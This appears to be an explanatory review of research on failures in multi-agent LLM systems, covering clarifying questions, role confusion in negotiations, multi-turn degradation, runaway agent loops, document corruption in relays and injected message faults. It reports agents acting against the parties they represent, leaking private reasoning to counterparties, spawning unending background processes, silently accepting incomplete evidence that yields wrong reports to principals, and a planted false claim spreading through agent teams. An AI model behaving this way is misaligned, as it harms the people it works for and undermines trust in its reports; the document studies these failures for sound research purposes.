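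In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that telling models to ask clarifying questions wasn't enough. The models either asked about every query, including the clear ones, or asked questions so vague that the replies didn't supply the missing information. For example, a user who writes "book the hall for Friday" and gets back "could you tell me more about your needs?" has to spend time answering without being asked which Friday they mean.

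Li and colleagues therefore propose to train models with a separate reward for each of the two skills. The reward for a good question compares how probable a fixed reference model finds the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

gain = log p(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log p(correct answer | conversation without it)

One reward is high for a clarifying question such as "Which Friday do you mean?" if the reply makes the right date much more probable. A vague question earns close to nothing. A second reward depends on whether the query was really ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. Both rewards need training examples in which someone has recorded the correct answer and marked the ambiguous queries. These records are easy to get for factual questions. For purchases, people would have to say what they had wanted, including things they never thought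 to mention.

A test of whether agents ask for clarification also needs cases in which they should act without asking, since otherwise an agent that always asks would get full marks. *AgentAbstain* pairs each scenario that has a missing or ambiguous detail with a version in which the agent should act, and runs both in a working software environment. It can therefore measure whether agents ask when the answer affects what they are about to do.

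### Questions at handoffs

In *AgentAsk*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the use of questions within teams of agents. Annotators first labelled the errors in messages between agents in 824 logs of such teams at work. Corrupted content, such as a wrong intermediate result, made up 36.8% of the errors, and missing details made up 29.1%. In another 27.3%, two agents used the same name or symbol for different things. In the remaining 6.8%, an agent passed the work to another agent unsuited to it.

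The researchers then placed an extra model, the clarifier, at every handoff. It reads the outgoing message and either lets it through or asks one of the two agents one short question. The clarifier was a small model, Qwen-3-4B, trained first to imitate a more powerful model's questions and then with reinforcement learning. A question earned a point if no second question was needed and lost a point if one was, with a further penalty for repeated questions. In a separate run, GPT-5 served as the clarifier without this training.

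In one of their examples, a student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday, and the agents have to work out how many pages are left. One agent took a quarter of the whole book instead and was about to pass on "50 pages left". The clarifier asked whether "one quarter" referred to what remained after Monday, and the agent corrected the figure to 60.

The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini in four existing multi-agent systems and worked on five standard problem sets in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The small clarifier raised average scores by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, for instance from 79.1% to 82.6% in one system. GPT-5 as clarifier raised them by 4.4 to 4.7 points. On a set of school mathematics problems in one of the systems, the small clarifier raised the score by 1.6 points and made the run 8% slower and 5% more expensive. GPT-5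 raised it by 1.8 points, but the run took 29% more time and cost 34% more. Lin and colleagues don't report how often the clarifier asked questions, so readers can't calculate the average gain per question.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The summary says the trained clarifier improved scores by up to 4.69 points, but in the results that gain came from GPT-5, and the trained clarifier's best average gain is 3.45. The summary also says the added delay is below 10%, while the detailed results include delays of 16%, 17% and 19%. For a clarifier trained by a rival method, the paper prints twenty scores that match those of the systems without any clarifier to two decimal places. Either that clarifier never made a difference or somebody copied the wrong rows. The improvement is probably real, since it appears in all four systems, but its exact size is less certain.

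Whether one question was enough also depended on the kind of error. No further question followed in 82.5% of cases when a detail was missing, 75.4% when content was corrupted, 58.3% when references had shifted, and 49.5% when work had gone to the wrong agent. The result could still be incorrect even if no further question followed.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the act of asking. The clarifier's question about the book practically contains the right answer, much as a good reviewer's hint would. Lin and colleagues compare runs with and without a clarifier, so they can't separate the benefit of a question from the benefit of a second model reading every message. This problem is greatest with GPT-5, which is far more capable than the agents it was questioning and could have solved many of the problems itself.

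The agents in the *AgentAsk* experiments could usually answer the clarifier by rereading the problem, because its text contained everything they needed. The buying agent in the hall example can't do that, because only the hall's agent has the price list. A question could be much more useful when the other agent has information the asker lacks, but the asker then relies on that agent to answer correctly. The experiments include no such case.

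## Experiments on long conversations between two agents

Two agents bargaining over a booking may exchange twenty messages before they settle, and each agent rereads the conversation before every reply. A mistake in the fourth message can therefore still affect the twentieth. A person in the conversation would probably object to the mistake at some point, but without a person, one of the agents has to notice it.

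### Buyers that talk like sellers

Role confusion means that an agent loses track of whom it represents or what it is, and speaks or acts as someone else. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customers' agents negotiate with sellers' agents over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies to find out how often this happens. In one conversation, the hotel's agent offered a room with late checkout for $160 a night. The customer's agent replied "I've saved that offer for you" and asked if it could help with anything else. The hotel's agent then confirmed the booking. The researchers, who work at Salesforce, use the term "echoing" for cases where an agent drops its assigned identity and takes on the language, viewpoint or aims of its partner.

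Each agent had private instructions, tools and a scoring rule. In the hotel scenario, the customer's agent was looking for a king-size bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150 a night. It gained a point for every dollar below that price and lost a point for every dollar above it. The hotel's agent scored points for profit and extras. The agents communicated only through text, and a conversation ended when they made a deal or had each taken 12 turns. The researchers tested 22 versions of the customer's agent, which differed in model or reasoning effort, against three sellers in more than 2,500 conversations.

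About 93% of the conversations ended in a deal. GPT-4o read these and judged whether either agent had spoken out of role. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o in 91.1% of the cases they checked. The paper reports a check of 150 conversations, but its percentages fit a sample of 90, in which the reviewers confirmed 39 of the 45 cases GPT-4o had marked and found two it had missed. The rates depend quite a lot on which model is the judge. On another sample, GPT-4o marked 28.0% of conversations as echoing, while three other models marked between 38.3% and 46.2%.

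| Model of the customer's agent | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the kind of sale |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supplies |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the kind of sale |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the kind of sale |

The differences between models are too large to attribute to errors by the judge, and the low rates of the two Llama models suggest that size and general ability don't explain them either. The rates also varied with the kind of sale, by about 43 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers replaced the sales with a medical consultation, most models stopped echoing. The researchers suggest that the doctor's clear authority keeps the roles apart, but Llama 3.1 8B echoed in 30% of the consultations,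 more than in the sales.

Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that echoing leads to worse terms for one of the parties, and their examples show that it can be either party. A car dealer's agent asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera, and the buyer's agent replied as if it were the dealer, offering the car with the camera for $35,000. The dealer's agent accepted, so the confusion saved the buyer $1,000. In another case, a purchasing agent wrote a formal offer to sell 100,000 battery cells at $3.20 each, right after the supplier's agent had said it had no details on such cells. An agent that stays in role can also get a bad deal. The paper's example of a customer's agent that kept its role ends with a room at $175, although the instructions printed for that scenario set a maximum of $150.

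On average, echoing began at turn 7.6 of conversations that lasted 9.6 turns, so it tended to start shortly before the deal closed. The researchers suspect that attention to the original instructions fades as a conversation grows. The stage of the sale could also be responsible, because closing a deal involves sentences such as "your booking is confirmed", which usually come from the seller. An experiment with slower negotiations could distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers didn't vary the length of the conversation separately from the stage of the sale.

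Models that reasoned before replying echoed only slightly less often than those that did not (32.8% of conversations compared with 37.7%), and the level of reasoning effort (low, medium or high) made no difference. Firmer instructions helped some models a little, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations even when told that it represented only the customer and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue.

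The best remedy was to make the agent fill in two fields for each reply, one stating its role and one containing the message. The software passed only the message to the other agent. This reduced echoing to 9% among the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The researchers couldn't try it on the Gemini models, which included the worst performer, because those models didn't support using the required format together with tools. Restating the role every few turns disrupted the conversation.

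### Why the missing person may matter

Developers train chat models largely on conversations in which a person asks for something and the model helps. Chat software also labels each message as coming from the user or the assistant. When an agent is trying to book a room, the hotel's offers may arrive labelled as user messages, which normally come from someone the agent should help. The agent may then ask the hotel, "Is there anything else I can assist you with today?", because its training included many replies like this, even though the hotel is the one providing the service.

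If this explanation is right, sellers' agents should slip less often, because a seller's job is closer to an assistant's. Shekkizhar and colleagues did find more echoing among customers' agents. But they tested 22 customers' agents, including those that ran on the worst model, and only three sellers' agents, so the choice of models may account for some of the difference. They also had no human sellers, so the experiment can't show whether the same agent would have kept its role when talking to a person. The researchers didn't compare models before and after their training as assistants, or look inside a model as it slipped, so the explanation is plausible but remains a conjecture.

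Part of the problem may have a much simpler cause, which is how software labels the conversation history. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) paired agents playing a client and an adviser, and changed only how the software presented the history to the client agent. The standard version used ordinary role labels, which can mean different things to the two agents. The other version marked each message as either the agent's own or its partner's. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the standard labels, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new labels.

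That is a large effect for such a small change, so checking the labels is a good first step for anyone building agents that talk to each other. The labels probably don't explain the earlier rates, because Shekkizhar and colleagues already gave each agent its own version of the history. But the result does cast some doubt on the lowest of those rates. An automatic judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, depending on the pair, although people had found no echoing in any of them. A rate of 2% from such a judge could therefore consist entirely of false alarms.

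Models also imitate each other when neither is buying anything. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. With a copy, each model settled into its own characteristic way of talking, whatever the topic, even when neither side had a position to defend. In mixed pairs, the models moved towards each other by unequal amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The study measured similarity of text, style and opinions, which doesn't show whether an agent still serves its user, since a buying agent can adopt a hotel's tone and still act in the buyer's interest. Still, a buying agent may behave differently with each new seller, which tests against only one seller won't reveal.

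*ATC* (2026) proposes that an agent drifts because its role instructions stay the same length while the conversation fills up with other agents' work. If so, the agent should drift towards another agent's role rather than in a random direction. In a pilot analysis, movement away from an agent's own role correlated with movement towards another role (a correlation of 0.76). This result fits both this proposal and the explanation based on training.

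### Forgotten terms and early guesses

An agent can keep its role and still lose track of what the other side has said. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. For example, one piece of a puzzle is the question of how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs, and another is the fact that two melt every 15 minutes. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. They were only about 5% lower when all the pieces came in a single message, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several turns.

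The models could still do the tasks but became erratic. Their best runs got 16% worse, while the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. They tended to guess missing details early, propose a full solution and keep it even after the user supplied the real details. They also relied most on the first and last messages. A buying agent that behaves this way might assume at the start that cleaning is included, and keep calculating with 500 euros after the hall's agent mentions a cleaning fee halfway through.

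When the simulated user repeated all the pieces of information in a final message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%. It scored 90.9% when given the same pieces without the preceding conversation, so its earlier wrong attempts seem to have kept lowering its score even after it had all the correct information. A buying agent that suspects a misunderstanding might do better to start a new conversation from the agreed terms than to add another reminder to the old one.

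These models are from 2025 or earlier, and the simulated user only supplied information and never bargained. Later studies reproduce the effect but also find models that largely avoid it. *Found in Conversation* (2026) measured drops of at least 31% on mathematics problems, then recovered between 75% and 100% of the loss by training models on such conversations. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the problem persists when models have access to retrieved documents, but that at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

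GPT-5 did well in one test and badly in another. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how assistants use earlier evidence as the conversation changes, and GPT-5 stayed correct throughout on 76 of 100 items. Claude Haiku 4.5 became less reliable and made more mistakes about where its evidence had come from. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. Some of that fall may reflect harder follow-up questions, since the patients weren't just adding details to their first question.

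Programming is a closer parallel to a contract that must keep its old terms while gaining new ones. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models, most of them older, over eight rounds of changing requirements. Depending on the model, the code lost some previously correct behaviour in 40% to 73% of tasks, and later rounds rarely restored it.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models get lost because they misunderstand what the user intends, not because they lack the necessary capability. The models' good scores when a single message contains all the pieces support this explanation, as do the gains from training. If it is right, agents need better habits of checking what the other side means, and a more capable model won't necessarily have them.

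### Which offer is current

In a negotiation, new messages often cancel old ones. Suppose the hall's agent offers Friday for 500 euros, then Thursday for 450, then Friday again with cleaning included. A buying agent that combines these offers carelessly may think it has Friday for 450. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tests how well models keep track when users change a detail or switch to a different request during the conversation. Accuracy was up to about 30% lower than when users gave the complete request in one message. Conversations that combined several kinds of change were harder still for GPT 5.1 and 5.5, so newer models also have this problem.

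Two agents can also disagree because their messages cross. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, had agents arrange meetings between a professor and up to seven students or teaching assistants, each with a private calendar. Another message may arrive while a model is writing its reply, so agents in group chats answered proposals that others had already changed, and one professor's agent kept asking for availability that an assistant's agent had already given. With only two agents, if the hall's agent raises its price while the buying agent is writing "agreed", each side can have a record that supports a different price.

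In some runs, the professor's agent gave different assistants different times for what should have been one group meeting. By default, it had a separate conversation with each assistant and could not see the other conversations when it replied. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the professor's agent and seven assistants, none of the ten runs succeeded. When the researchers put all the conversations into one shared history, nine of ten succeeded. Smaller differences in this study mean little. With only one assistant, success rose from 70% to 100%, probably by chance, since separate and shared histories should be almost the same in that case. Sharing the history also caused new mistakes, such as students' agents mistaking an existing meeting with an adviser for the new one.

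### Conversations that nobody ends

After two GPT-5.4 agents had arranged a single meeting, they often kept thanking each other and acknowledging each other's thanks. Chugh and colleagues counted an average of 162 messages per run for a task that needs only a few. When one of the two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the average was 19. Each average comes from ten runs that varied widely, but the difference is large. All ten GPT-5.4 runs counted as successes because the meeting was in the calendars, so the success rate did not reveal the problem. The agents also passed some of their internal reasoning to each other, and in a negotiation the seller could learn from it how much the buyer is willing to pay.

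*MARG* (2024), a system in which several agents review scientific papers, ran into "unending pleasantries" once the work was done. Its developers had the software step in whenever an agent repeated an earlier message exactly. Agents in the meeting experiments tried to answer every message by default, so a polite reply to "thank you" could prompt another reply. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) shows that a loop can develop without any task or instructions. Many conversations between two models became repetitive after some steps and stayed that way. The study cut replies off at 50 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have affected the pattern.

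Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the best-known case, which took place in a shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the second phase, an agent called Claudius ran the shop and another, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive. The two discussed business in their own chat channel. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents had talked all night and drifted into discussing "eternal transcendence". In one message, Cash celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes in which the business had supposedly gone from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Claudius replied with an "ultimate final confirmation".

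Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots. It suspects that training to be helpful caused many of the shop's problems, including decisions that suited a friend better than a business. Cash was supposed to impose discipline, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Firmer instructions eventually stopped the nightly talks, though Anthropic didn't test the instructions against a comparison. The company also doesn't say how often the talks happened, so the case shows that agents with a real job can drift like this but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

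Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 Anthropic report on a related pattern in conversations without a task. When copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk to each other, more than 90% of their conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm. That would fit the messages between Cash and Claudius, but Ko and Geiping describe the phenomenon as poorly understood, and the 90% figure doesn't measure how often it happens between agents with a task, such as booking a hall.

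Some endless runs are instead caused by the program around the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes software in which a model's output can trigger another resource-intensive action, whose result goes back to the model, with no effective limit on the number of rounds. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which studied agents with access to email, chat and files, found conversational loops that used up resources, and harmless requests that led agents to start background processes with no condition for ending. A cap on the number of turns would limit the resources used by both kinds of loop, but two agents cut off mid-negotiation may still disagree about whether they have a deal.

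## Experiments on chains of agents

After two agents reach an agreement, one of them often has to pass the result on, as the buying agent did when it instructed the payment agent to pay the hall's invoice. The payment agent took no part in the negotiation and has only the information in that message. Some researchers study what happens to information in such chains by having a model process the same text repeatedly and measuring how much of the information remains. Others deliberately corrupt a message and track the effects.

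### Relays in which nobody plants an error

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, modelled their experiment on the children's game in which each player whispers a message to the next. A language model translated an English text into another language and back, then repeated this with the result, for 100 rounds in all. The texts were book summaries, film scripts and news articles of 100 to 200 words. After each round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet split the new version into single facts and checked how many of them the original supported. A version that merely left something out could still score well, so the researchers also compared the wording.

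One of the news items reported that a lorry driver had to pay a fine after his load fell and wrote off a car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated the item into Thai and back. After two rounds, the car was worth "up to £50,000". After ten, a bus had received a $50,000 fine, and after fifty, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation. A payment agent at the end of this chain would have the wrong currency and payee.

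Losses were small with French, German and Dutch, and largest with Thai. Mistral 7B lost more than Llama throughout. On the news articles, the average slope of the factual score for Llama was −0.004 with French and −0.018 with Thai, and for Mistral it was −0.007 and −0.038. These slopes are useful only for comparison, because a steady loss of 0.038 per round would bring the score from 1 to 0 in 27 rounds.

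The average scores declined gradually, although some chains lost nearly everything early on. An average over many texts can't show whether a single text loses accuracy gradually or in a few large steps. When two models took turns and each round passed the text through French, Thai, Chinese and German, the original supported only 5.4% of the facts in the resulting text after ten rounds and 4% after 100.

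Mixing models did no clear additional harm. With Thai, a chain that alternated at random between Llama and Mistral did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone. With French, Mohamed and colleagues report additional distortion, but the slope they give for the mixed chain is the same as Mistral's. The randomness of a model's word choice mattered more. With almost no randomness, Llama's factual score on the French chain fell in the first two rounds and then stayed level, but at the highest setting it kept falling. All of these models are small and now old.

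*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) describes a much more realistic relay. The researchers gave 19 models pairs of editing tasks in which the second reverses the first. In one pair, the model splits an organisation's ledger into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing a correct answer for every task.

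They chained ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and started a new session for each edit. The 310 sets of real documents came from 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and film subtitles. For each field, a program broke the edited document into its components and compared them with those of the original. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not. The table shows the average scores of nine of the models. A score of 100% means the document came back intact.

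| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2% | 74.9% | 66.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4 | 91.7% | 69.0% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4% | 46.1% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

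On average, the 19 models lost about half of the document. Models that performed similarly at first could diverge later. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. Results also varied greatly by field. Seventeen models preserved Python programs almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Models typically reproduced a document almost perfectly for several round trips, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Losses of at least 10 points in one round trip made up about 80% of the total loss. Better models had fewer of these large losses and had them later.

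Weaker models did damage mainly by deleting content and the strongest mainly by altering it, which is probably harder for a reader to spot and may be hard for another model too. Laban and colleagues tried using GPT-5.4 and several standard measures of text similarity to judge how similar two versions were, but none explained more than a quarter of the variation in the specialised programs' scores.

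Results were worse on longer documents. GPT-5.4 finished with 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Its result in the main experiment was 71.5%. Removing unrelated files from its input raised this to 77.8%, while giving it simple tools to edit files and run code lowered it to 68.3%, though better-designed tools might have helped. Newer models may well lose less, since the GPT models in the test improved from 14.7% to 71.5% within 16 months.

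The experiment measures how much damage repeated rewriting does by itself, and its relay differs from a chain of agents. The same model did every step, and it could not ask the previous session what it had meant. The model also rewrote whole documents at every step, a risk that a buying agent avoids if it forwards the hall's invoice unchanged. But agents with different owners have different instructions and information, so they can misunderstand one another in ways that a relay can't reproduce.

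### The relay and the independence formula

Laban and colleagues also report how many relays had at least one large loss by a given point. These figures can be used to test the formula for independent errors, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. In the table, q is the share of relays with a large loss in the first round trip, and n is the number of round trips.

| Model | q | 5 round trips: formula | 5 round trips: measured | 10 round trips: formula | 10 round trips: measured |
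|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 28.5% | 26.6% | 48.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 52.1% | 40.4% | 77.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 52.7% | 42.5% | 77.6% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 14.9% | 55.4% | 57.4% | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.3% | 76.7% | 69.2% | 94.6% | 79.5% |

After ten round trips, the formula's figure is too high for all 19 models, by 27 points for Claude Opus 4.6. This is probably because documents differ in difficulty. The hard ones suffer a large loss early, and those that remain are mostly easy ones, such as Python programs, which stay intact over many rounds. Most sets of documents also came with fewer than ten pairs of editing tasks, so the researchers repeated some, and a model that has handled an edit correctly once can probably do so again. One would expect errors to cluster this way when every agent in a chain runs on the same model.

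GPT-5 had slightly more early losses than the formula predicts, so the formula's error isn't always in the same direction. The formula also covers only whether a relay has gone wrong. When the researchers extended some relays to 100 edits, the documents kept deteriorating, though more slowly, and GPT-5.4 ended below 60%. A developer who measures the error rate of one step and applies the formula would probably overestimate how many long runs go wrong, and wouldn't learn how badly they do.

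### Deliberate faults in messages between agents

In a relay, the researcher sees the damage but can't control where it begins. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) controlled the starting point by intercepting messages after one agent had written them and before the next agent read them. Its first author, Jinhao Zhou, is not the Zhou who argued against natural language between agents. The study concerns faults in communication rather than misreadings as such, but a message that lost a condition on the way looks the same to the receiver as one from which the sender left the condition out.

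The agents worked on 100 tasks from five collections. Three use test copies of a shopping website, an administration site and a discussion forum. The other two consist of bugs in real software and office jobs in a simulated company. The researchers built the teams with AutoGen and ran them on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, repeating every combination three times.

The researchers arranged the agents in three ways. In the sequential workflow, a planner gives the task to a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. In the hierarchical workflow, a single supervisor delegates the task, checks the returned evidence and makes the decision. The workflow they call flat is like the sequential one, except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent.

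One kind of fault removed the request to the worker. In the other five, the evidence handed off near the end was missing, late, incomplete, altered or out of date. The researchers planned 16,200 runs with a fault, and the fault took effect in 15,882 of them. Of these, 80.2% ended in failure. The failure rate varied only moderately between kinds of fault, from 73.4% for late messages to 85.5% for incomplete ones.

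Every run behind the 80.2% figure contained a fault, and most of the faults struck late, when there was little opportunity to recover. The figure therefore does not estimate how often agent teams fail in normal use. In a separate set of 3,600 runs, the researchers disturbed the underlying network, for example by losing or damaging packets of data. In 36.0% of those runs, they recorded no effect on the messages the agents received. The main experiment shows what tends to happen once damage has reached an agent, but it does not measure how often damage reaches one.

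Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the run continued without an immediate rejection or stop and failed later. They could classify 8,335 failures, about two thirds of the total, and 20.7% of these were silent. That average depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose to include, because the rate varies widely between faults.

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Evidence arrives with content missing | 76.2% |
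| Evidence arrives with its meaning altered | 26.3% |
| An out-of-date version arrives | 10.0% |
| The request to the worker never arrives | 2.3% |
| The final handoff never arrives | 0% |
| The final handoff misses its deadline | 0% |

### Why an incomplete message passes unnoticed

An agent waiting for a message can't continue without it, so a simple timer can detect that the message is missing. An incomplete message is harder to detect because it arrives on time, from the right sender and in a valid format, so the receiver carries on. To notice the gap, the receiver would have to know what the message should have contained.

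Suppose the hall's agent offers the room at "500 plus the usual charges", and a summary along the way shortens this to "500". The buying agent now has a price within the limit and no reason to ask anything, whereas it would have asked again if the whole offer had disappeared. Altered information might be easier to catch because it can contradict something the receiver already knows, which may explain why failures involving altered information were silent less often.

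An example from the forum tasks shows both the problem and a weakness in how the researchers counted it. They removed three required pieces of evidence from the worker's message. The verifier accepted what was left, and nothing in the record indicated an error. The final answer was the expected one, but the run failed because the evaluation also required the answer to rest on the removed evidence.

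The rule is reasonable because a verifier that approves incomplete evidence will sooner or later approve a wrong answer. The agent that mistook a budget of 500 for a number of guests likewise found an affordable hall only by luck. But Zhou and colleagues don't say how many of the failed runs had the right answer. The 76.2% therefore measures how often a failure to pass the evaluation went unnoticed, and the share of these failures that would have harmed a user could be considerably lower.

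The same difficulty affects comparisons between tasks. In the flat workflow, altered evidence led to failure in 99.6% of shopping runs but only 3.1% of software runs. Incomplete evidence led to failure in 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of software runs. The software tasks required explicit evidence for the final decision, so runs failed when some of it was missing. In the shopping tasks, the agent might already have completed the action on the website when the fault changed the evidence for it. The principal could then receive a wrong report of a correct purchase, and an agent that believed the report might buy the item again.

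### A second path for the evidence

The flat workflow succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, compared with 3.3% for the sequential workflow and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. This difference comes largely from the design of the experiment, so it is not strong evidence that the arrangement of the agents decides how much damage a fault can do. The flat workflow's direct path to the deciding agent carried a copy of the worker's evidence from before the interception, so this agent usually had the undamaged evidence whatever happened to the other copy.

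The flat workflow succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than the sequential one when the final handoff was lost, and 42.3 points more often when the handoff's content was altered. The difference was less than one point when the request to the worker or a result from one of the worker's tools was lost, because these faults occurred before the two paths divided and so affected both.

So the result provides little evidence about flat teams in general, but it helps in deciding where a second path is worthwhile. The path should start at a source the error hasn't reached. In the hall example, sending the payment agent two copies of the buying agent's message wouldn't help, since neither mentions the limit. Sending it the principal's limit directly would let it compare 620 with 500.

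An undamaged copy sent by a second path did little to reduce silent failures. Among matched runs with complete records, the second path reduced the overall failure rate from 94.6% to 32.1%, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% to 16.6% of runs and made up more than half of the remaining failures. Nearly all the silent failures involved incomplete or altered evidence. The second copy helps when the first is missing, but an agent that accepts an incomplete message because it looks normal may never compare the two. The rule about evidence could also explain part of this result.

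An agent can also recover by obtaining the information again. In the administration tasks, DeepSeek agents in the sequential and hierarchical workflows sometimes lost the table of data that a tool had returned. In 82 of 110 such runs, the agents got another table in a later step, and 74 of the 82 runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. In 110 comparable runs, the final handoff was lost after the worker had already finished. No agent used a tool again in these runs, and none of the runs succeeded.

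Changing the model helped much less than adding a second path. In the 1,408 cases that the researchers could compare across all workflows and models, changing the model fixed 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat workflow fixed 19.3% to 27.0%. None of the three models was among the strongest available, but a stronger model also can't use evidence it never receives.

These figures bear on another assumption of the independence formula, that one error is enough to spoil the result. Zhou and colleagues looked separately at runs that succeeded when there was no fault. In the sequential and hierarchical workflows, a fault turned about 97% of these into failures, close to what the formula assumes. In the flat workflow the share was between 37% and 62%, depending on the model. If only a share h of errors spoils the result, the formula becomes

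1 − (1 − qh)ⁿ

With a misreading rate of 4% and five handoffs, this gives 18.0% for h = 97%. For h = 50% it gives 9.6%, the same as with checks that catch half of the misreadings. These figures are rough because most of the faults affected a single handoff near the end, and misreadings at earlier handoffs may be easier or harder to recover from.

### Repairing the damage

Zhou and colleagues then tested two kinds of protection. One resends lost requests and ignores duplicates, so that resending doesn't repeat an action. The other checks the evidence against a specification of what it must contain and fetches it again from the source if anything is missing or inconsistent.

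Without protection, 106 runs in the main test failed. Resending messages and ignoring duplicates fixed 72 of them, and checking the evidence fixed the other 34. Neither method could have replaced the other. The first raised success from zero to 100% when messages were lost or arrived twice, but did little for bad evidence. Checking raised success from 55.6% to 100% when evidence was incomplete, and from 50.0% to 100% when it was attributed to the wrong item or person. The payment agent that pays an invoice twice needs protection against duplicate messages, and the buying agent that overlooks a fee needs its evidence checked.

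The perfect scores come from small samples, since the percentages are consistent with 36 runs for each kind of fault. On the forum tasks, checking the evidence raised the success rate to 77.8%, from 44.4% with incomplete evidence and 33.3% with altered evidence. The rate was also 77.8% without any faults, so the check removed the effect of the faults but not the agents' other mistakes.

Repair worked only while the correct evidence was still available somewhere. In one series, each condition had 18 runs with protection. When the fault damaged only the first delivery, all 18 sequential runs recovered. When it also damaged the replacement, no sequential run recovered, but all 18 flat runs still succeeded through their second path. When the fault reached that path too, the flat runs also failed.

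The test also found errors that did not show up in the success rates. In one group of flat runs without protection, every run succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted wrong or incomplete evidence. Checking the evidence removed these errors without changing the success rate. This added little overhead because the software fetched evidence again only when a check failed. Compared with fetching it again every time, this saved two web requests in each run without a fault, or about 15% of requests in the sequential workflow.

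The hard part for a buying agent would be writing the specification. In these experiments, developers knew in advance which evidence a task required. A specification for hall bookings could easily include a total price, a date and a cancellation deadline, but it would not cover a condition that nobody thought to list.

### What the amplification figures measure

Other researchers report that teams of agents amplify errors, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false claim in the instructions of a team's first agent and counted how many agents came to rely on it. The claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six toolkits tested, every agent in the team eventually adopted it, even in teams that included a reviewer.

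They describe the spread with a formula borrowed from models of contagion. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t, then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The product runs over all agents j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that a message from an agent relying on the claim persuades its reader, and δ is the chance that an agent relying on the claim stops doing so. When Xie and colleagues fitted the formula to their data, β ranged from 37%, in teams where all agents talk to each other, to 92%, in chains.

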